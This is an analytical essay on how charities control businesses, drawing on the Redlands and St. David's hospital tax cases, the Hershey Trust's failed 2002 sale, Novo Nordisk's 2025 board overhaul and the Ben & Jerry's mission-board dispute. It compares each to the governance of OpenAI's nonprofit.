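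### Redlands: a veto is not enough

The U.S. Tax Court decided *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a case about a surgery centre in California, in 1999. In 1990 a charitable hospital group and Surgical Care Affiliates (SCA), a national company, formed a partnership that bought 61% of the centre. The group then created a charity, Redlands Surgical Services, whose only activity was to hold its share of the partnership. The IRS refused to recognise the charity as tax-exempt.

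The charity and SCA each chose two of the partnership's four managing directors. The charity had used its votes to block several proposals to expand the range of operations at the centre. The court accepted this but thought it showed little about who controlled the existing operations. The charity could not make the centre offer a new service or change its prices without the vote of a director SCA had chosen.

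The charity also could not remove the manager, an SCA subsidiary that received 6% of gross revenue. The same SCA executive had signed the management contract for both sides. The contract ran for at least 15 years, and the manager alone could extend it for another ten. The partnership could end it early only for a breach or insolvency, and the charity could give notice of a breach only if one of SCA's directors voted against SCA's own subsidiary.

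If the directors deadlocked, either partner could send the dispute to arbitration. The charity said neither had ever done so. But the arbitrators would not have had to consider the charitable purpose, so the charity could not have counted on them to protect that purpose.

The court then looked for informal influence that made up for the charity's weak rights and found none. The charity had no paid staff, and it was in debt to SCA until 1992. An agreement for the charity's parent to supervise the quality of care had lapsed after one year, and the charity's lawyers learned of this only in 1998, during the case.

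Redlands argued that the court should consider what the centre did rather than who controlled it. The centre's record gave this argument little support, because it provided no free care and only 0.8% of its procedures were for patients on Medi-Cal, California's insurance programme for the poor. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in a short opinion, *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001).

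### St. David's: rights that a charity might never use

St. David's, a charity in Austin, Texas, had a much better record. It was short of money in 1996 and put all its hospitals into a partnership with HCA, a chain of 180 hospitals. The partnership's emergency rooms treated people who couldn't pay, and the City of Austin vouched for its charitable work. The IRS withdrew St. David's tax exemption anyway. St. David's paid the tax, sued for a refund and won without a trial.

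The Fifth Circuit set that victory aside in *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003). The judges had no doubt that the hospitals did important work for Austin, but they held that a charity loses its exemption if it cedes "formal or effective control" to a for-profit partner. They worried that HCA could have set most of the terms, because St. David's had needed the deal to survive while HCA merely wanted to enter a new market.

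Control gives the charity a way to keep free care going when it becomes expensive, whereas a good record in one year doesn't show what a hospital will do then. A reasonable objection is that this approach could penalise a hospital that treats every poor patient without that control and spare one that does the minimum under a charity's firm control.

St. David's had more rights than Redlands, and the judges went through them one by one.

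| What St. David's could do | Why the judges doubted its value |
|---|---|
| Choose half the board and block any motion | It could not start anything without HCA, and the board handled only major decisions |
| Dismiss the chief executive alone | It had taken no action when the chief executive failed to produce required reports on charity care |
| Dismiss the manager, an HCA subsidiary, for endangering the exemption | It might not act without HCA's consent, and a new manager might be no better |
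| Sue if the manager neglected its duty to the community | Lawsuits are too slow and costly for everyday decisions |
| Dissolve the partnership | It could do so only after a change in the law, and would then have to stop competing in Austin for two years |

The most telling detail is that the partnership agreement required a report every year, yet nobody seems to have prepared one until the IRS began its audit. St. David's had the power to dismiss the person responsible, but it doesn't claim to have imposed any penalty.

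The charity's strongest right was to dissolve the venture, but this was also its least believable threat. Two years out of the Austin market would have been a nuisance to HCA, which had hospitals all over the country, but St. David's worked only in Austin and would in effect have ceased to exist. HCA knew this, so it had little reason to fear dissolution.

The judges left it to a trial to decide whether St. David's had lost control, and on 4 March 2004 a jury found that the charity had kept enough of it (Sullivan and Mack, 2004, *Court Decision and IRS Revenue Ruling Provide Additional Support*). The government chose not to appeal. A loss could have cost the charity nearly $40 million in back taxes, interest and penalties, according to HealthLawBlog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004).

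The verdict shows that a charity can pass the test with half the votes, a 45.9% stake and a manager from its partner whose contract runs until 2050. The jurors gave no reasons, so it is unclear which right persuaded them. Mondaq's *Federal jury issues taxpayer favored ruling in whole hospital joint venture* warns other charities not to assume that the power to remove a chief executive will always be enough.

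Two months later the IRS accepted equal voting in its ruling on the teacher-training venture, where the university alone controlled what was taught and the company chose the locations and technical staff. Sullivan and Mack call this the first time the IRS explicitly said that a charity need not have a majority. But the venture was only a small part of the university's work, so the ruling doesn't settle how much control a charity needs when it puts everything it owns into one partnership. The IRS still acts in clear cases, as when its *Determination Letter 201744019* (2017) withdrew the exemption of a hospital owner that had leased its hospital to a for-profit operator and kept only an advisory role.

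These decisions raise two questions. The first, from the 1998 ruling and Redlands, is whether the charity can start something as well as stop it. The second, mainly from the Fifth Circuit, is whether the charity would ever use its strongest right. That is harder to answer from documents, which may be why the judges wanted a trial.

### Why a corporation is different

When a charity owns a corporation that pays its own tax, the corporation's activities don't normally count as the charity's. The charity can therefore own a business that serves no charitable purpose without having to prove that it controls the business.

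The charity then risks being too involved in its subsidiary. A guide published by ACC, an association of company lawyers, cites a 1987 IRS memorandum warning that a parent must not control its subsidiary's day-to-day operations. If it does, the IRS may treat the two as one. National Law Review's *New private letter ruling disregards separate existence* describes a nonprofit that failed to win an exemption for this reason. Among other problems, it had no evidence that its subsidiary would pay a fair price for its technology. Choosing directors or vetoing a sale should be safe, since parent companies routinely do both.

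A charity can also lose some leverage by using a corporation. St. David's had leverage over its manager, an HCA subsidiary, because it could dismiss the manager for endangering its tax exemption. A charity that owns a separately taxed corporation can't normally tell investors that it would lose its exemption by giving them too much control. In OpenAI's case, the pressure to keep the nonprofit in charge came from the attorneys general instead.

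The corporate form also affects whether the owner is a public charity or a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. Charity A avoided private foundation status because hospital care, provided through the partnership, remained its main activity. The OpenAI Foundation normally can't count OpenAI Group's research as its own activity. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* nevertheless concludes that the foundation qualifies as a public charity.

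### OpenAI under the hospital test

The hospital cases had some direct bearing on OpenAI's first structure, because OpenAI LP was a partnership. Aprill and colleagues cite St. David's as a favourable precedent for that structure. According to the nonprofit's tax return, the partnership agreement barred activities that would endanger the exemption. In 2025 the coalition that petitioned California's attorney general argued that the nonprofit was violating its exempt status, but OpenAI (2025) denied this. The operating company chose to be taxed as a corporation, and OpenAI Group is also a corporation, so applying the test to the whole business is hypothetical.

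| | 2019 structure | 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|
| Can the charity start action? | Yes, as manager of the whole business | Directly on safety, and otherwise by replacing directors |
| Does the mission come before profit? | On everything | On safety and security |
| Who runs the business each day? | The company's executives | The company's executives |
| Would the charity use its strongest right? | It dismissed the chief executive, then took him back within five days | Nobody knows |

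On paper, the 2019 structure gave the nonprofit more control than even Charity A had, because investors chose none of the directors. But it shared the weakness the IRS saw in D's venture, where the charity's directors would depend on executives for information, and the one the Fifth Circuit saw in St. David's, which would have been hurt most by carrying out its own threat.

The 2025 structure falls somewhere between A's and D's. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, whereas A appointed three of its venture's five. But A's directors could decide the venture's budget and services, and they had to put the community first. OpenAI Group's directors may weigh shareholders' profits when they make such decisions, and the Foundation cannot veto those decisions.

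A also planned to choose community leaders who did no business with the hospital. Several of the Foundation's directors run companies that buy from OpenAI. In St. David's, the government objected that two of the charity's appointees were doctors at the partnership's hospitals. The judges thought the government might be right that the board wasn't independent, but did not treat this as decisive.

The Foundation's strongest right is to replace the company's directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people voting would be removing themselves or their colleagues. If the Foundation became only the "grantmaking organization" that Bret Taylor described, it would be in much the same position as D, whose grants did not help it.

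OpenAI's situation differs from the hospital cases in several ways. Those cases focus on a for-profit partner with votes and a management contract. OpenAI's investors have neither, and in 2023 the pressure came from employees and a supplier of computing power. Counting board seats would not reveal that pressure, but a court could take it into account by asking, as the Fifth Circuit did, whether a charity would use its rights.

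Hospitals also have a fairly clear standard to meet. An official can check whether an emergency room turns away people who can't pay, but there is no similar check on whether a new AI model benefits humanity. And because the tax test is about private profit, not danger, a charity that kept complete control of an AI company and released its models carelessly could still pass.

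## Hershey and Novo Nordisk: charities that control listed companies

The hospital charities had to share power with partners that had equal votes. The charities behind the American chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk can outvote all other shareholders combined, even though both companies are publicly traded. In 2002, Hershey's charity decided to sell the company but was forced to give up. In 2025, Novo Nordisk's charity wanted a different company board and got one within a month.

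### Most of the votes with a minority of the capital

Hershey's Class B shares carry ten votes each and its common shares carry one, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at THE HERSHEY COMPANY*, a shareholder proposal. The Milton Hershey School Trust, which pays for a boarding school for disadvantaged children, owns nearly all the Class B shares. Hershey's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists the trust's holdings, and Hershey's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) gives the company's total share count.

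| Early 2026 | Common shares | Class B shares | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Trust | 2.1 million | 54.6 million | 28% | 79% |
| Everyone else | 146.0 million | About 1,500 | 72% | 21% |

Control can require even less capital. If a fraction b of a company's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, the holder of the ten-vote shares has a majority when 10b is greater than 1 − b, or when b is above one eleventh (about 9%). A charity could therefore sell most of its shares, invest the money elsewhere and still choose the company's directors. Control through OpenAI's Class N stock requires no financial stake.

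The Novo Nordisk Foundation also controls a majority of its company's votes. Fried and Reiter explain that it appoints most of the directors. Danish law lets employees elect half as many directors as the shareholders do.

Such arrangements are more common in Europe than in the United States, where tax law limits how much of a business a private foundation may own. The Hershey trust is exempt because it counts as a "supporting organization", a category that Congress seems to have created partly with this trust in mind (Klick and Sitkoff 2008, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*).

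### Hershey tries to sell, 2002

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded the school for orphan boys in 1909. In 1918, after her death, he gave its trust nearly everything he owned, including his shares in the company. The gift changed how managers ran the business, even when the trustees gave no orders. Hershey's immediate successor worried so much about the effect of cocoa prices on the school's income that he rationed chocolate during the boom after the Second World War instead of building more factories. He also built silos to hold a huge reserve of beans.

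By 2002 Hershey shares made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion. The collapse of the energy company Enron had reminded the trustees of the danger of depending on one company, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to spread their investments. The trust's founding deed gave them full power over investments and did not require them to keep Hershey. They decided to sell the whole company, rejecting alternatives such as having Hershey buy back some of the trust's shares.

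The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 25 July. Hershey's chief executive had tears in his eyes when he told employees, and he said publicly that he disagreed with the sale. Residents of Hershey, the Pennsylvania town that grew up around the factory, held a "Derail the Sale" rally and put up signs reading "Don't Shut Down Chocolate Town". Fisher, who was running for governor, and his opponent, Ed Rendell, both opposed the sale.

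In August Fisher asked the local court that supervises trusts to block any sale. His main witness was a former Hershey chief executive, who predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and might close the main plant, which was nearly a hundred years old. The trustees' investment adviser testified that the trust's portfolio was twice as risky as a typical college's. On 4 September the judge halted the sale. He expected a buyer to cut jobs and noted that the trust's income had always covered the school's costs.

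Legal experts quoted in the press thought the trustees would win their appeal. But on 17 September, before the appeals court had ruled, the trustees met for ten hours and voted ten to seven to reject every bid. The highest was $12.5 billion in cash and shares from the chewing gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees' chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. On 18 September the appeals court upheld the judge's order, four to one.

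In November Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would step down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Four new trustees, all from central Pennsylvania, would join the board.

The trustees had 77% of the votes and a deed that let them sell, but the sale threatened people outside the company who could pressure elected officials. The trustees found it easier to replace the company's directors. In 2007, soon after Hershey announced layoffs, plant closures and a new factory in Mexico, its chief executive resigned and the trust replaced several directors.

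### What the sale was worth

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the failed sale cost. Their method, called an event study, compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement that the wider market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

They estimated a and b from how Hershey's shares moved with the S&P 500 index of large American companies over the 100 trading days before the news.

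| Date in 2002 | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Trustees plan to sell | 25.3% | −0.2% | 25.5% |
| 4 September | Judge halts the sale | −4.1% | 0.6% | −4.7% |
| 5 September | Trustees appeal | 2.5% | −0.6% | 3.0% |
| 18 September | Trustees have given up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

Hershey's abnormal return on a typical day was about 1.2% in either direction, so chance can't plausibly explain the movements at the announcement and the cancellation. Because the study covers only one company, Klick and Sitkoff also checked how often Hershey's shares had moved this far on 600 randomly chosen days. The movements at the announcement and the cancellation still clearly met the usual standard of statistical significance, but the fall on 4 September no longer did.

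Some of the July rise may have had other causes, since three of Hershey's competitors also had unusually good days. Adjusting for their share price movements lowers Hershey's abnormal return to 22.6%.

Klick and Sitkoff put the cost of blocking the sale at $2.7 billion for all shareholders, of which the trust's share was about $850 million. Both figures look too high, because Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% price rise to the company's value after the rise, $10.7 billion, instead of its value the day before, about $8.5 billion. The earlier value gives a gain of about $2.2 billion, of which the trust's 32% share was about $700 million.

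The price alone can't show why investors thought the company would be worth more after a sale. They may have expected better managers, a buyer that would overpay, or a company that took more risks. Klick and Sitkoff illustrate the last possibility with a choice between a project that is certain to earn $100 and one with a 60% chance of earning $200. The second is worth $120 on average, and an investor with shares in many companies would choose it. Trustees with more than half of their money in one company might prefer the certain $100. Klick and Sitkoff argue that the explanation hardly matters, because in each case the trustees could have obtained the extra money for the school by selling.

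That argument works for the trust but not for society as a whole. Klick and Sitkoff also conclude that blocking the sale made society poorer, but some of the shareholders' gain might have come from layoffs, which the judge expected. The share price doesn't measure what those workers and their town would have lost. Klick and Sitkoff answer that the trust lost $62,000 per Hershey employee (about $51,000 on the lower estimate), a high price for protecting jobs that might have survived anyway.

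### Pupils or voters?

Fisher argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, so trustees may not run one in a way that harms the public. The trustees replied that the public benefits from a charity's work, in this case the school, not from jobs at a company whose shares the charity owns. The deed supports the trustees because it names only the school as a beneficiary. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* calls Fisher's argument novel and his handling of the case "outrageous". If he was right, an attorney general could stop a charity from selling almost any business a town depends on, whatever the charity's purpose.

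Fisher's conduct also suggests that he had voters in mind. His office had encouraged the trustees to diversify, and in court it conceded that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified. Yet during his campaign for governor, he claimed in television advertisements to have saved more than 6,000 jobs. Rendell, who defeated him, also opposed the sale. Almost any elected official in Fisher's position would have been under the same pressure.

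It is less clear that the pupils lost much. The trust was already earning more than the school spent, and the school had no more pupils in 2005 than in 1963, although its fund had grown much larger. Another $700 million might have stayed in the fund. The better argument for selling was that a crisis at Hershey could have left the school short of money.

No such crisis came. The trust's Hershey shares were worth $3.3 billion at the end of July 2002, and the shares it holds now would be worth about $9.5 billion at their June 2025 price. But the proceeds of a sale would also have grown, and with less risk if the trustees had diversified. In 2016 Hershey still made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments, according to Lincoln Daily News, which quotes Sitkoff as saying the trust was exposing money for needy children to "needless risk".

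Fisher therefore seems to have served local voters more than pupils, and even the voters may have gained less than they hoped. Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open, but Hershey stayed independent and announced plant closures less than five years later.

Pennsylvania also changed its law in November 2002 to require trustees of a charity to consider how their investment decisions affect a community that depends on a business they own. Before selling control of a listed company that the founder gave to the charity, trustees must notify the attorney general and the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, they must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary, either to keep the company viable and prevent a serious loss to the trust, or to protect the trust's charitable purpose. The Hershey trust can still choose the company's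 directors, but it is much less free to sell control.

The trust now supervises Hershey partly through shared directors. Three of the 11 people on Hershey's board in March 2026 were also directors of the trust company that acts as trustee, and one of them, Maria Kraus, was chair. Hershey describes them as a "direct link" to its controlling shareholder. Unlike at OpenAI, where the boards also overlap, most of Hershey's directors do not serve on both boards.

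### Novo Nordisk replaces its board, 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes some of the world's best-selling drugs for diabetes and weight loss. In 2025 the Foundation disagreed with the company's directors about who should sit on the board. The directors proposed adding a few people with new skills while maintaining continuity. The Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration", according to a company statement quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive (2025).

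On 21 October, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that chair Helge Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors would not stand for election at a special shareholders' meeting. The board said it had called the meeting after considering that the Novo Nordisk Foundation held a majority of the votes. The Foundation agreed with the decision and proposed its own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, as the new chair.

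At the meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, the seven directors stepped down and Sørensen became chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The Foundation and Novo Holdings, which manages its investments, had proposed every candidate, according to the notice of the meeting (Novo Nordisk, 2025). When one candidate dropped out, they chose not to name a replacement and left the new board to find two more members for the annual meeting in March 2026 (Novo Nordisk, 2025).

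The old directors knew that the Foundation had the votes to remove them, so they left before a vote was held. OpenAI's nonprofit board had an equally clear right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it could not make the dismissal last.

### Why the Foundation's decision held

The Foundation was well placed to judge the company for itself. Sørensen had run the business, and Kasim Kutay, the chief executive of Novo Holdings, was already on the company's board and stayed there. The dispute was also about what skills the board needed, which a controlling shareholder can assess without secret evidence from others. OpenAI's outside directors, by contrast, had relied on two executives for much of their case against Altman.

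The Foundation also had successors ready. It named its candidates for chair and vice chair when the dispute became public, and investors had more than three weeks to consider them. The company explained the disagreement in a few plain sentences. OpenAI's board had neither a dependable successor nor a clear public explanation.

Novo Nordisk's employees had much less reason to revolt. The Foundation was replacing part-time directors, not the chief executive, and the change did not threaten a payout the staff were counting on. Four directors elected by the employees kept their seats, so the staff still had a say on the board. A drug company would also be harder to move to a rival over a weekend, because its value lies largely in patents, factories and approved medicines that departing employees can't take with them.

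The Foundation therefore had little to lose if the threat was carried out. It risked losing seven directors it already wanted to replace, whereas OpenAI's directors risked losing nearly the whole workforce.

Finally, other shareholders could disagree with the Foundation's choice of directors without suspecting that it wanted the company to earn less. The old board said it had called the meeting in the interest of the company and its shareholders, and the Foundation could say the same about its candidates. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, faced a board whose members were willing to consider the company's destruction.

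The Foundation's success left its board less independent of the company's. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (January 2026) reported that critics contrasted OpenAI's overlapping boards with the Novo Nordisk Foundation's "fully independent board". By then Sørensen had chaired both the Danish foundation and its company for two months. If the company's new strategy fails, he will have to judge it for the Foundation after approving it as the company's chair. The two Danish boards still overlap far less than OpenAI's, but the Foundation's board is no longer "fully independent".

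### Do foundations make good owners?

Novo Nordisk is one of many successful Danish companies controlled by foundations, as Fried and Reiter point out. Another is the brewer Carlsberg. They also quote the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who conclude that Novo Nordisk maximises the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do. A company can therefore thrive under a foundation, though these examples don't show that foundation control causes the success.

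Companies left to foundations are usually already successful, so they may have been stronger than average from the start. Those that failed later are also easy to forget. Long survival is ambiguous evidence too, because a company protected by a foundation's control could stay independent for decades whether or not its managers were good. Fried and Reiter note that the Novo Nordisk Foundation's control deters takeover bids and makes campaigns by activist hedge funds all but impossible.

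A fair comparison would start with companies of similar age, size and industry at the time their founders gave up ownership, and follow both the failures and the successes. The Hershey study avoids part of this problem by comparing one company with itself from one day to the next, but it covers only one charity and measures investors' expectations rather than outcomes. Its result still counts against a strong version of Hwang and Lund's theory that a credible purpose can replace monitoring by shareholders. Hershey had one of the best-known charitable purposes in American business, yet its shares rose by a quarter when investors thought the charity was giving up control.

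### When the mission needs the profits

Comparisons between these charities and OpenAI's need care, mainly because both charities need their companies to make money. The Hershey trust pays for its school partly from Hershey's dividends. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four objectives: to give the company a stable basis for its business and research, to support medical research, to support hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Fried and Reiter argue that the Foundation achieves the first just by keeping control, while the other three require cash from the company.

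Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a charity owns for income from companies that it owns to carry out its mission. Fried and Reiter place Hershey in the first group and OpenAI in the second. Hershey's directors must put shareholders first, and a trustee who chose directors to act differently would be neglecting the school. OpenAI Group's directors must ignore profit when safety is at stake. Fried and Reiter therefore warn OpenAI's investors not to be reassured by the older companies' records.

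They slightly overstate the case in writing that a shared interest in profit rules out severe conflict. For decades, concern for the school's income made Hershey more cautious than other shareholders wanted, and all of those shareholders lost money when the sale collapsed in 2002. But the trust and the other shareholders were on the same side that year, and the pressure to accept less money came from the attorney general and the town.

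Neither case shows what would happen if the charity told the company to give up profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation could, for example, tell the company to sell a profitable drug at cost in poor countries. This might seem to fit the Foundation's humanitarian objective, but other shareholders would lose money and could no longer assume that the Foundation shared their goals. They might sell their shares or sue, and managers paid in shares might leave. The Foundation would have the same majority of the votes as in 2025, but using it would be far riskier.

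The OpenAI Foundation partly resembles both kinds of owner. Its mission may require it to hold back a profitable model, but its grants depend on the value of its shares. When OpenAI restructured, Bret Taylor wrote that the more the company succeeds, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth". The Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on its company's success in the same way.

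## Ben and Jerry's: a mission board inside a company it did not own

From 2000, the independent board of Ben and Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, held reserved powers over the company's social mission, while a profit-seeking owner, the consumer goods group Unilever, controlled everything else. The board did not belong to a charity, owned no part of the company, and had only a contract to rely on. OpenAI's nonprofit had much stronger rights over its business, but both boards had to defend a mission against investors who wanted a return. By January 2026, none of the independent directors remained on the Ben and Jerry's board.

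### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the company in 1978 and kept control through special shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, and several rivals wanted to buy the business. Page and Katz (2012) argue that corporate law did not force the directors to sell. The directors could have tested the takeover defences that the company and the State of Vermont had each put in place, but they accepted Unilever's offer of $43.60 a share.

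According to a court filing by the independent directors and their allies (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026), Unilever asked its lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, to help design a governance structure that would set its bid apart. A later filing, the foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), quotes Soiefer as saying the board would be permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

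Ben and Jerry's became a close corporation. Vermont law lets the shareholders of a close corporation restrict the board's powers or do without a board. Fried and Reiter describe how the 2000 agreements divided authority.

| Subject | Who was responsible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | The board | Any change had to be consistent with the historical mission |
| Integrity of the brand | The board, which could stop the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | A majority had to judge reasonably that the decision would harm the brand's essential integrity |
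| Charitable giving | The board | Unilever promised contributions for at least ten years |
| Finance and operations | Unilever | It could not prevent the board from meeting its obligations |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever | It had to consult one or two directors in good faith |
| Everything else | Unilever | None listed |

The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive. Independent directors held the other nine and chose their own successors. At first, a firm called Meadowbrook Lane could name two of the nine, according to the merger agreement attached to Cohen's *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022). Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

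Directors served one-year terms. The independent directors picked the candidates for their seats, and Unilever, as the only shareholder, promised to elect them. Their place on the board therefore depended on Unilever keeping that promise every year.

### Two quiet decades

For about twenty years, the board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board says it objected that this would betray the social mission, and that Unilever gave way. The board also resisted cheaper ingredients. The directors sometimes considered suing Unilever but did not.

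The factory dispute suggests that the board had influence beyond its listed powers, since closing a plant looks like an operational decision. Unilever had bought a brand known for its activism, and a public quarrel with the board responsible for its mission could have damaged that brand. Unilever therefore had a reason to compromise, as long as giving way would hurt it less than a quarrel.

### Sales in the West Bank

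Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben and Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. An amendment that October limited the licence to the State of Israel, but Zinger kept selling in the settlements. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so he apparently could not stop.

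On 19 July 2021 Ben and Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. It cited its values and said it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that promise against the board's wishes, and the board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position.

The company presented the decision as a matter of human rights. Its opponents, including Israel's government and many American politicians of both parties, saw it as support for a movement to boycott Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and so did a group of Unilever's investors.

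In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by permanently transferring to him the rights to run the business in Israel and the West Bank under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The board voted five to two to sue Unilever, with Unilever's two appointees against. Unilever replied that the deal had already closed (Fortune, 2022). In August a judge refused to block the deal, as the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection (2022) reported.

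The two sides settled that December, and the ice cream stayed on sale in the West Bank. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, would choose the groups, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. A later amendment added $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

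### How the independent seats emptied

The peace lasted less than two years. Unilever rejected the groups Mittal chose for the first payment, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found its refusal reasonable. In November the board sued again, saying Unilever had stopped it four times from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and had threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members (Fortune (2024)). In later versions of the complaint, the board accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring Ben and Jerry's and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

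In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company. Unilever said the charity's trustees had resisted an audit. In September, according to Fortune (2025), Greenfield wrote that the independence he and Cohen had negotiated "in perpetuity" was gone.

By December 2025 Unilever had moved its ice cream brands into a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, keeping a stake of just under 20%. As the split took effect, Magnum changed Ben and Jerry's by-laws. The new rules limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Directors also had to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Six of the eight sitting directors had left by 23 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's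 *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). The two who remained had links to the owner.

Magnum says its changes comply with the merger agreement, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. The former directors call the changes an unlawful purge. In April, Judge Kevin Castel denied the directors' request for an emergency order because they had waited almost four months to make it, according to benjerry1, a newsletter that supports them.

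### What is left of the lawsuit

On 21 August 2026 Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the charity could sue on behalf of Ben and Jerry's. He wrote that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing for the company, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He also made Magnum the main defendant in Unilever's place.

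The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. They can also sue on their own behalf over $2.5 million in donations and the almond payments, which they say Unilever failed to make, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The eligibility claim matters most for other mission boards, because it may settle whether an owner that has promised not to remove directors can disqualify them instead.

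Ten days after the ruling, Ben and Jerry's named three new independent directors with experience in fields such as civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Magnum had indicated in January that it would appoint a new chair, who would appoint the other independent directors. If Magnum followed that plan, the new directors owe their seats indirectly to the owner they are supposed to check, though they may care as much about the mission as their predecessors did.

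Mittal is suing both companies for defamation in San Francisco, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum accuses her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Cohen is organising a boycott and wants Magnum to sell the brand to investors who share its founding mission. He told Fortune (2026) that opponents of a much bigger company need to fight "in the court of public opinion instead".

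### Where the agreement failed

The agreement separated mission from operations, but Zinger's licence involved both. The board could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark, while settling a lawsuit and transferring a foreign business looked like financial and operational matters, which Unilever controlled. The board's veto also applied to the chief executive's actions, whereas Unilever itself made the deal. The two sides settled in 2022 before any court ruled on their dispute. In the investors' case, a judge found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the board's 2020 resolution, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

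The mission was just as hard to define, because each side could quote part of the same sentence in the company's articles. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) reports that Unilever argued the mission had to remain nonpartisan, a word the sentence uses. But the sentence also describes the mission as progressive and includes the aim to "eliminate injustices" in international as well as local communities.

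The veto also did little to help the board speak publicly. The board could stop the chief executive from publishing an advertisement, but it had no staff to publish a statement of its own. Everyone at Ben and Jerry's, including the people who ran the website, reported to a chief executive whom Unilever had appointed. As a result, the board's most important announcement included a sentence it opposed. The 2022 settlement was meant to fix this by requiring the company to judge the chief executive partly on cooperation with the board. The former directors say Unilever then pressured the chief executive for cooperating.

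The rule against removing directors also did not stop Magnum from changing who was eligible to serve, though a court could still rule otherwise. OpenAI's 2025 agreements are stronger on this point because they let the OpenAI Foundation veto by-law changes that disproportionately harm it.

Finally, the agreement gave the right to enforce it to the wrong party. If Unilever broke its promises, Ben and Jerry's was entitled to a court order, but Unilever owned Ben and Jerry's. The former directors argued that unless they could sue on the company's behalf, their rights would depend on Unilever policing itself. Castel accepted that the board's authority and the limits on its power to sue were "in tension", but enforced the limits.

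This ruling takes away some of the leverage the board had in 2022. Unilever's lawyer argued that year that the board could not sue the company's "single, 100% shareholder" (BNN Bloomberg (2022)), but nobody yet knew whether a court would agree, and Unilever settled. The OpenAI Foundation is less exposed to this problem because it is a separate corporation with its own shares and contracts, and two attorneys general can act if its directors will not.

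### Did the board do too much?

Most critics of mission boards expect them to do too little and give in when money is at stake, as in the "amoral drift" argument. Fried and Reiter argue that mission boards may also do too much. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss, but does not say which dispute or which side.

Fried and Reiter argue that directors who choose their own successors don't answer to investors, and that no pay scheme can reward them for benefiting society, because nobody can measure that benefit well enough. Such directors may therefore impose large costs on investors and still damage their own mission. Fried and Reiter call this "Ben & Jerry's risk". They believe this happened at Ben and Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, the only two companies they know of where such a board could override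 investors and investors could not dismiss it.

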